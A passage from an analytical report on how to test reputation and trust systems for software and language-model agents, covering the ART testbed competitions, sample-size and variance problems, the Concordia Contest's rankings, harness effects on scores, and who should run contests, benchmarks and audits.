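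Besides the copies, the loss of a supplier could explain what happened to IAM. In the original final, IAM had bought most of its useful opinions from Sabatini, which was the first agent to drop out in the 2006 experiment. In the next game, IAM's two copies had to do without Sabatini, and one of them came last with 85,299. Joey, which never bought opinions, won with 130,797. To separate the two explanations, a tester could run one game with a single IAM and no Sabatini, and another with two IAMs and Sabatini.

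Chance may also have influenced the results. Each removal depended on about ten games, and a mistaken removal changed the population for every later round. Carbo and Molina also ranked the agents by total earnings since the start. A few agents dropped out in a different order, but the final populations stayed the same. This is somewhat reassuring, but repeating the whole sequence with new random conditions would be a better check.

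The simple "dummy" agents that organisers added to competition games also affected the scores. When Carbo and Molina left them out of the 2007 games, entrants earned much less because they had lost the easiest agents to exploit. Skill at exploiting dummies may not help an agent deal with competent strangers.

Carbo and Molina do not claim that their ranking is fairer than the official one. Which ranking is more relevant depends on the market. If many owners will copy whichever agent wins, its performance against copies of itself matters a lot. A client who sends one agent into a varied market would learn more from the original competition.

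### Repeated runs with language-model agents

Fixing the market conditions removes only part of the variation, because a language model normally chooses each piece of its output partly at random. The same agent may therefore pick a different seller when it meets the same market again. Settings that reduce this randomness do not always make a commercial model's answers repeatable, and they may change how the agent behaves.

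A small pilot can show how much of the variance comes from the agents' own randomness. The tester runs one agent twice in each of, for example, 20 markets and compares the variance in its results within markets with the variance across them. If a quarter of the variance remains within markets, pairing can reduce the number of runs by at most three quarters. In the supply-chain contest, the agents' own randomness was minor, but that may not be true of language models.

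Recent studies of reputation among LLM agents often report few runs. Ren and colleagues averaged their results over five runs, and Lei and colleagues ran each version of TruthMarketTwin five times. One of the tests by Zhou and colleagues had 40 questions. Chard and colleagues used 100 random seeds, but only with scripted agents.

Five runs per version can reliably detect a difference only if it is at least about twice the standard deviation between runs. Five runs are therefore enough to detect the largest effect Ren and colleagues found, a rise in cooperation from 9 to 93 per cent when agents had ratings and gossip. When Ren and colleagues removed only the gossip, cooperation fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Detecting a drop that small with five runs would require a standard deviation between runs of no more than one or two points.

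Counting agents instead of runs makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Five runs with 20 agents each give 100 results, but agents in the same run influence one another. If r is the correlation between the results of agents in the same run and m is the number of agents per run, the effective sample size is the total number of agents divided by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With r at 0.3, the 100 agents provide about as much information as 15 independent ones. Adding runs helps more than adding rounds or agents to each run.

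This advice is hard to follow because runs are expensive. Suppose one agent chooses a good partner in 60 per cent of cases and another in 70 per cent, and each run ends in one choice. The tester needs about 350 independent runs per agent to detect the difference. At a hypothetical $5 a run, the comparison costs about $3,500, and a third agent adds $1,750. Pairing and short scenarios that end once the agent has chosen a partner can both lower the cost.

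The choice of opponents matters more when agents share an underlying model. If most entrants run on the same model, their market may resemble the later rounds of Carbo and Molina's experiment, when most of the agents were copies. A tester should run each agent in a varied population, in one where half the other agents share its model, and in one made up entirely of copies. If the agent's rank changes across these populations, the tester should publish a separate result for each.

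Ten agents running on one model do not provide ten independent tests of a reputation system. If the system helps all of them, the benefit may depend on a habit of that model. Testing the system on several models from different developers gives better evidence that it will work elsewhere.

A company may also update a commercial model without renaming it. If a tester runs all of agent A's games in March and all of agent B's in May, an update in April could create a difference between them or hide one. Alternating the agents' runs over the same days protects the comparison when both use the same model. If they use different models, an update may affect only one of them, and alternating doesn't help.

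If a provider offers a fixed, dated version of a model, the tester should use it and record the date of every run. Otherwise, the tester can rerun the same few markets every week with an unchanged agent. If that agent's results shift by more than they usually vary between runs, this suggests that the model has changed, and the tester should rerun the older agents before comparing them with new ones. An openly available model that the tester stores and runs locally won't change unless the tester changes it, but it may not be the model that clients use.

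## Choosing who builds and runs the test

Carbo and Molina could re-examine the ART rankings years after the competitions because the entrants' code and the settings of the games were public. If a team builds a simulation for one paper and doesn't release the code, others can't check its results this way. Whoever runs a test also chooses the attacks, the rival methods and the measure of success, and each choice can change which method ranks first.

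### What a shared test can bring to light

The designers of AFRAS tested it in several simulations of their own. They checked whether its reputation estimates stabilized, how well-meaning recommendations affected it, and how it performed when dishonest providers and recommenders colluded. AFRAS had no rules for acting on its estimates, but its designers didn't have to deal with this until they prepared it for ART. Carbo and Molina-Lopez call the omission a flaw in a model they had already published and tested.

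Jelenc and colleagues describe a testbed as something a neutral party provides, so that authors no longer choose their own measures. Suppose an author compares a new trust model with an equally good existing one on five unrelated measures. The chance that the new model leads on at least one of them is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 per cent. Real measures overlap, so the true chance is lower, but an author who can choose the measure after seeing the results will usually find a favourable one.

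Authors who run their own tests also have to rebuild their rivals' methods. In *Reputation assessment*, Taylor, Barakat and colleagues (2018) tested a new reputation system in a simulated marketplace against systems "analogous to those found in the literature". A rebuilt method may lack a detail that made the original work, and its builder has little reason to spend weeks tuning it. In a competition, each team enters its own agent and has a reason to tune it, because it wants to win.

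The most damaging results about the older trust models, however, came from outside ART. Kerr and Cohen defeated five of the models in a market they had built themselves, and they had no reason to go easy on the four that were other people's work. An independent attacker can therefore provide much of the benefit of a shared test without a competition.

### How one game narrows the research

Entrants to a shared test have to adapt their systems to its rules. Because ART agents exchanged single numbers, the AFRAS team had to turn each number into a very narrow fuzzy set. AFRAS treats a narrow set as a reliable estimate, so a wild guess and a well-founded figure would have looked equally certain. The competition therefore could not show whether tracking uncertainty in other agents' opinions was useful.

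ART also left out honest differences in preference. Every painting had one true value, and every appraiser wanted the same thing. Carbo and Molina list these shared preferences as a limitation of their results. In most markets, preferences differ. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, one customer of a delivery firm may care about punctuality and another about politeness. Models such as BLADE and HABIT learn how a witness's ratings relate to the buyer's own, so they can use reports from witnesses with different tastes. ART could have tested only how well these models handle errors and lies.

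Other research problems needed settings that ART did not provide. Some models assess a newcomer by visible traits it shares with providers the buyer already knows, which helps when agents join and leave often. Such models are of little use in a game with a fixed set of appraisers. Yu studied what happens when too many buyers send work to the same well-rated provider, a problem that trust research had largely ignored by assuming that providers could handle any number of requests. His thesis develops three methods, one for combining reports and two for distributing work, and describes a separate test setting for each.

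Prizes give entrants more reason to tailor their trust models to a single game. According to Carbo and Molina, ART's entrants wrote their models to win under its rules. Much of that effort, such as finding the best amount to spend on an appraisal, was useless outside the game.

These objections apply more to a test with one setting than to shared tests in general. A common engine could run markets with different tastes, newcomers or overworked providers, and other researchers could add their own settings. The operator would then have to decide which settings count towards a ranking, because a model designed for overworked providers may do badly in a market full of liars.

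### After the last ART competition

It is not clear why the organisers held no ART competition after 2008. The platform had known limitations, but in 2010 Carbo and Molina-Lopez still described the three competitions as successful and the testbed as widely accepted by part of the research community. They also describe how much work the testbed needed between competitions, when the ART team discussed, patched and updated the software in response to feedback from entrants and other researchers.

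These changes fixed problems but made the years hard to compare. In 2006 a game could hold only five agents. By 2008 it could hold more, and the appraisers' expertise could change during a game. The way of reporting earnings changed too. When Carbo and Molina reran the games under each year's rules, the winners earned a total of 114,753 for 2006, an average of 17,377 per turn for 2007, and a total of 2,690,281 for 2008.

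The software also cannot run one year's entrants in another year's testbed. IAM agents won in 2006 and 2007, but an agent called IAM came eighth out of eleven in 2008. Its rivals may have improved, or the new rules may have suited it less, and researchers cannot run the 2007 winner under the 2008 rules to find out.

Researchers kept building their own simulations. Kerr and Cohen published a paper on TREET in 2010, and Jelenc and colleagues followed with the Alpha testbed in 2013. Yu and colleagues explained in *Survey of Multi-Agent Trust Management Systems* (2013) that many researchers designed their own tests because ART did not cover all the conditions they cared about.

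Most recent work on LLM agents follows the same pattern. The main exception is a contest that covered cooperation in general rather than reputation specifically (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*). The table compares the contest with six studies of reputation.

| Study | Who built and ran the test | Who designed the methods or agents under test | Comparison |
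|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | The research team | The same team | Their system with parts removed |
| Sarker and colleagues | The research team | The same team | Three rating methods and no ratings |
| Yang and colleagues | The research team | The same team | Beta formula and a flat penalty |
| Lei and colleagues | The research team | The same team | Ratings with and without warrants |
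| Chard and colleagues | The research team | The same team | Several ways of using the scores |
| Zhang and colleagues (MiniRep) | The research team | The same team | Beta formula and other methods |
| Smith and colleagues | Contest organisers | 25 teams of entrants | One another and a baseline agent |

A team can test its own method without doing anything wrong, and several of these studies report results that count against their own systems. But nobody can rank the methods from their published scores, because no two studies used the same game. Yang and colleagues' penalty rule and MiniRep both did better than the beta formula overall, but one was tested on protecting buyers from false product listings and the other on combining answers to questions.

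### The Concordia Contest

The Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored the Concordia Contest, part of the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Its 197 participants made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered a final agent. From mid-September to mid-November, entrants could submit an agent once a day and receive a score on public practice scenarios.

Concordia is a simulation that works through text. Each agent reads a description of its situation and writes what it tries to do. A program called the Game Master decides what happens as a result, and a language model turns the outcome into a score. The contest used five settings:

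- In Pub Coordination, friends want to end up in the same pub but prefer different ones, and a pub may unexpectedly be closed.
- In Haggling, fruit merchants bargain over prices.
- In State Formation, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep their own people satisfied.
- In Labor Collective Action, workers decide each day whether to strike, which helps them only if enough others join in.
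- In Reality Show, contestants talk and then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

All the agents ran on the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Entrants wrote only the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations and decide what to put in the prompt. The organisers also limited how often an agent could call the model at each step. These rules kept costs down and stopped teams with more money from winning by using a better model.

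The organisers ran the final evaluation on 14 scenarios that entrants had not seen. In some, copies of an entrant's agent outnumbered a few of the organisers' agents. In others, the entrant's agent was in the minority. An agent that cooperates well with its own copies but cannot adapt to strangers would do well in the first kind of scenario and badly in the second. A few scenarios included uncooperative partners, to test whether an agent would let them exploit it.

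The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score in a scenario) to 1 (the highest). In one scenario the average was nearly 0.9. Only five agents did clearly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Because Gemma 2 9B was a small model even in 2024, these scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities they thought it would require. The average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. This result is more convincing because nobody could choose the labels to fit the scores.

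Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in practice than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents were overfitted to the practice scenarios. Luck could also explain part of the drop. Suppose a team submits 60 equally good versions of its agent and keeps the one with the highest score. If chance typically moves each score by 3 points, the highest score will be about 7 points too high on average, and the team should expect to lose those 7 points in the final evaluation. Organisers can separate the two effects by running the chosen version again on the practice scenarios.

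### Different winners from the same contest

The organisers ranked agents mainly by Elo rating, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into a single number. If one agent's rating is d points higher than another's, the chance that it does better in a game between them is, on the usual scale,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In the evaluation phase, the top entrant was rated 1588 and the second 1577, which implies a 52 per cent chance that the top entrant would beat the second. Even the 176-point gap between the best and worst entrants implies only a 73 per cent chance that the best would win.

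The organisers also ranked the agents by other methods. Copeland's method counts how many other agents each agent beats head-to-head. Ranked pairs starts with the clearest head-to-head wins and ignores any later result that contradicts them. An experimental method treats each run as a separate election instead of averaging the runs first. The five entrants with the highest Elo ratings then played a final against one another and the baseline. The table gives their places among all 26 agents in the evaluation phase and among the six in the final, with "=" for a tie.

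| Agent | Elo | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Run by run | Final (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= | 6 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 3 | 6 | 1= | 4= | 4 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4= | 3 |
| Baseline | 16 | 14= | 14 | 16= | 5 |

In Smith and colleagues' tables, the methods agree on the first three places in the final but not in the evaluation phase, where the agent ranked third by Elo rating is sixth by Copeland's method. For the evaluation phase, then, the tables do not support their statement that the same three agents were strongest under every method.

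The choice of opponents affected the rankings more than the choice of ranking method. In2ai_megamind was first or second by every method in the evaluation phase but came last in the final, behind the baseline. The winner of the final, taehun_cgcal, had ranked between second and thirteenth in the evaluation phase, depending on the method. If the organisers had skipped the final, they would have given first place to an agent that did badly against other strong entrants.

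However, playing every possible line-up is rarely practical. Choosing five players from 25 agents gives 53,130 line-ups, and playing each once at a hypothetical $5 per game would cost about $266,000. It is cheaper to draw a few hundred line-ups at random, including weak entrants as well as strong ones, so that the result does not depend on which five agents reached the final.

Reputation was only one element of the contest. Contestants in the Reality Show and workers considering a strike could gain or lose from what others thought of them, but none of the five settings was labelled with the ability to judge or use reputation. An agent could have won through persuasive talk alone. To use this format to test reputation, organisers would need to run the same scenarios with and without reports, and score how well agents judge and choose partners.

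### What the operator controls

An operator's choice of harness can affect a score as much as the choice of model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, reports two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent on one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text a model has in front of it as it works.

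Context management is likely to matter in reputation tests too, because an agent can use a partner's record only if the harness keeps it available. Suppose a seller cheats on every twentieth sale. If the harness keeps only the last ten dealings with each seller, the agent will see a spotless record half of the time, whereas the full record would show the frauds. A tester who compared two agents on different harnesses might conclude that one agent was more gullible when its harness had only kept less of the record.

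The standard harness allows a fairer comparison of models. A client buying the whole product, including its memory system, learns more from a run on the developer's own harness. An operator can publish both scores, as ARC Prize did, and say which one determines the ranking. The operator should also check that the developer's harness contains nothing written specifically for the test.

Using one model for everyone, as in Concordia, avoids most of this problem but makes the results depend on what that model can do. Gemma 2 sometimes produced text unrelated to the task, and agents lost track of their goals. A clever design may have scored badly because the model could not follow it. The entrants might rank differently on a stronger model, so an operator should rerun at least the top few designs on a second one.

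In Concordia, a language model also assigned the scores, so its judgement of what had happened affected every result. A reputation test has less need for a model to do the scoring, because if the tester has set the true quality of every partner, a simple program can calculate how well an agent ranked and chose them.

The operator is also responsible for upkeep. The Concordia organisers published the scenarios, the entrants' agents and the contest version of their software. Since Gemma 2 is openly available, other researchers can repeat the evaluation with the same model. But the 14 scenarios are no longer secret, so anyone running the contest again would need to write new ones.

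An operator who changes the scenarios or corrects an error should keep the old version running and test a few unchanged agents on both. If five such agents average 60 per cent on the old version and 50 per cent on the new one, the new version is probably harder, and a new agent that scores 55 per cent on it may be an improvement. ART entrants could not run in another year's testbed, so this check was not possible.

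An operator should also budget from the start to pay someone to find and fix mistakes after the launch, because researchers get little credit for maintaining other people's software. Otherwise, impossible tasks like those in ExploitGym may stay in the benchmark.

### Contest, standing benchmark or outside audit

An annual contest is useful when researchers don't yet know which designs work, because it attracts many teams at once. With 25 agents, 14 scenarios and 20 runs of each, the final evaluation takes 7,000 runs, or $35,000 at $5 a run. Practice runs can also be expensive. Running each of Concordia's 878 submissions once in each of the five settings would have added 4,390 runs, or about $22,000. Staff time to write scenarios and help entrants is extra.

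Hidden scenarios are easiest to keep secret in a contest, because the organisers use them only once, after entries close, and can then publish them for others to check. The main drawback is that the results go out of date. An agent released a month after the contest has no score until the next year, and the series may end, as ART's did.

Sponsors can have an interest in the outcome. Google DeepMind helped to pay for the Concordia Contest and developed the simulation, and several of its researchers were among the organisers. The agents also ran on a Google model. This probably had little effect on the ranking, because all the entrants used that model. Smith and colleagues say they compared it with others, including Llama and Mistral models, and chose it because it performed best for its cost. The same arrangement would be hard to defend in a contest between models from different companies.

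A standing benchmark, which accepts new agents all year, is more useful to clients choosing an agent now, but it needs permanent staff and a steady supply of new scenarios. An operator could write 40 scenarios a year, use ten each quarter and publish those ten when the quarter ends. Limiting each team to one scored entry per quarter would stop teams from submitting many versions and keeping whichever scored highest by luck.

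The operator of a standing benchmark will be under pressure from the companies it ranks, especially if they pay for their tests or give it early access to models. The operator can reduce this pressure by charging every company the same fee in advance and publishing all results, including those a company would prefer to withdraw. Funding from several sources also helps, because no single funder can then shut down the benchmark by leaving.

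In an outside audit, independent evaluators get internal access to an agent or a marketplace. They can see private data, such as refunds and fraud complaints, that no public test could include. The test scenarios also stay secret within the audit. However, audits are hard to compare because each examines a different system with different data.

Skilled staff are the main expense. The three people who investigated the July incident at OpenAI would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day to cover them all themselves. The company being audited can also limit the audit, as OpenAI did by setting the period the investigators examined.

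AI companies have recently promised more access of this kind. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The value of such a pledge depends on whether evaluators can choose which records to examine and can publish their findings without the company's approval. If the company pays the evaluators, it should not be able to end their contract because it dislikes a result.

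These pledges cover the companies that develop models. The operator of an agent marketplace decides how ratings affect sales and holds the fraud complaints, but it may be a different company that has made no such pledge. A client who wants to know whether its ratings are reliable would need an audit of the marketplace itself.

This field has many separate simulators, so a yearly contest on a common engine is probably the best place to start. The organisers could release retired scenarios as a public practice set, and open a standing benchmark if enough teams keep entering. Researchers with a new problem would still need to build their own settings, but they could build them on the common engine so that others can test other methods in those settings.

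Whichever form the test takes, the people who write the hidden scenarios should not enter agents or work for a company that does. The attackers should be independent of both the scenario writers and the entrants, and should receive a reward for each trust model they defeat. In each of the six reputation studies in the table, one team filled all three roles. A small research group can separate the roles without organising a contest, by exchanging trust models with another group and paying its members to break the ones they receive.
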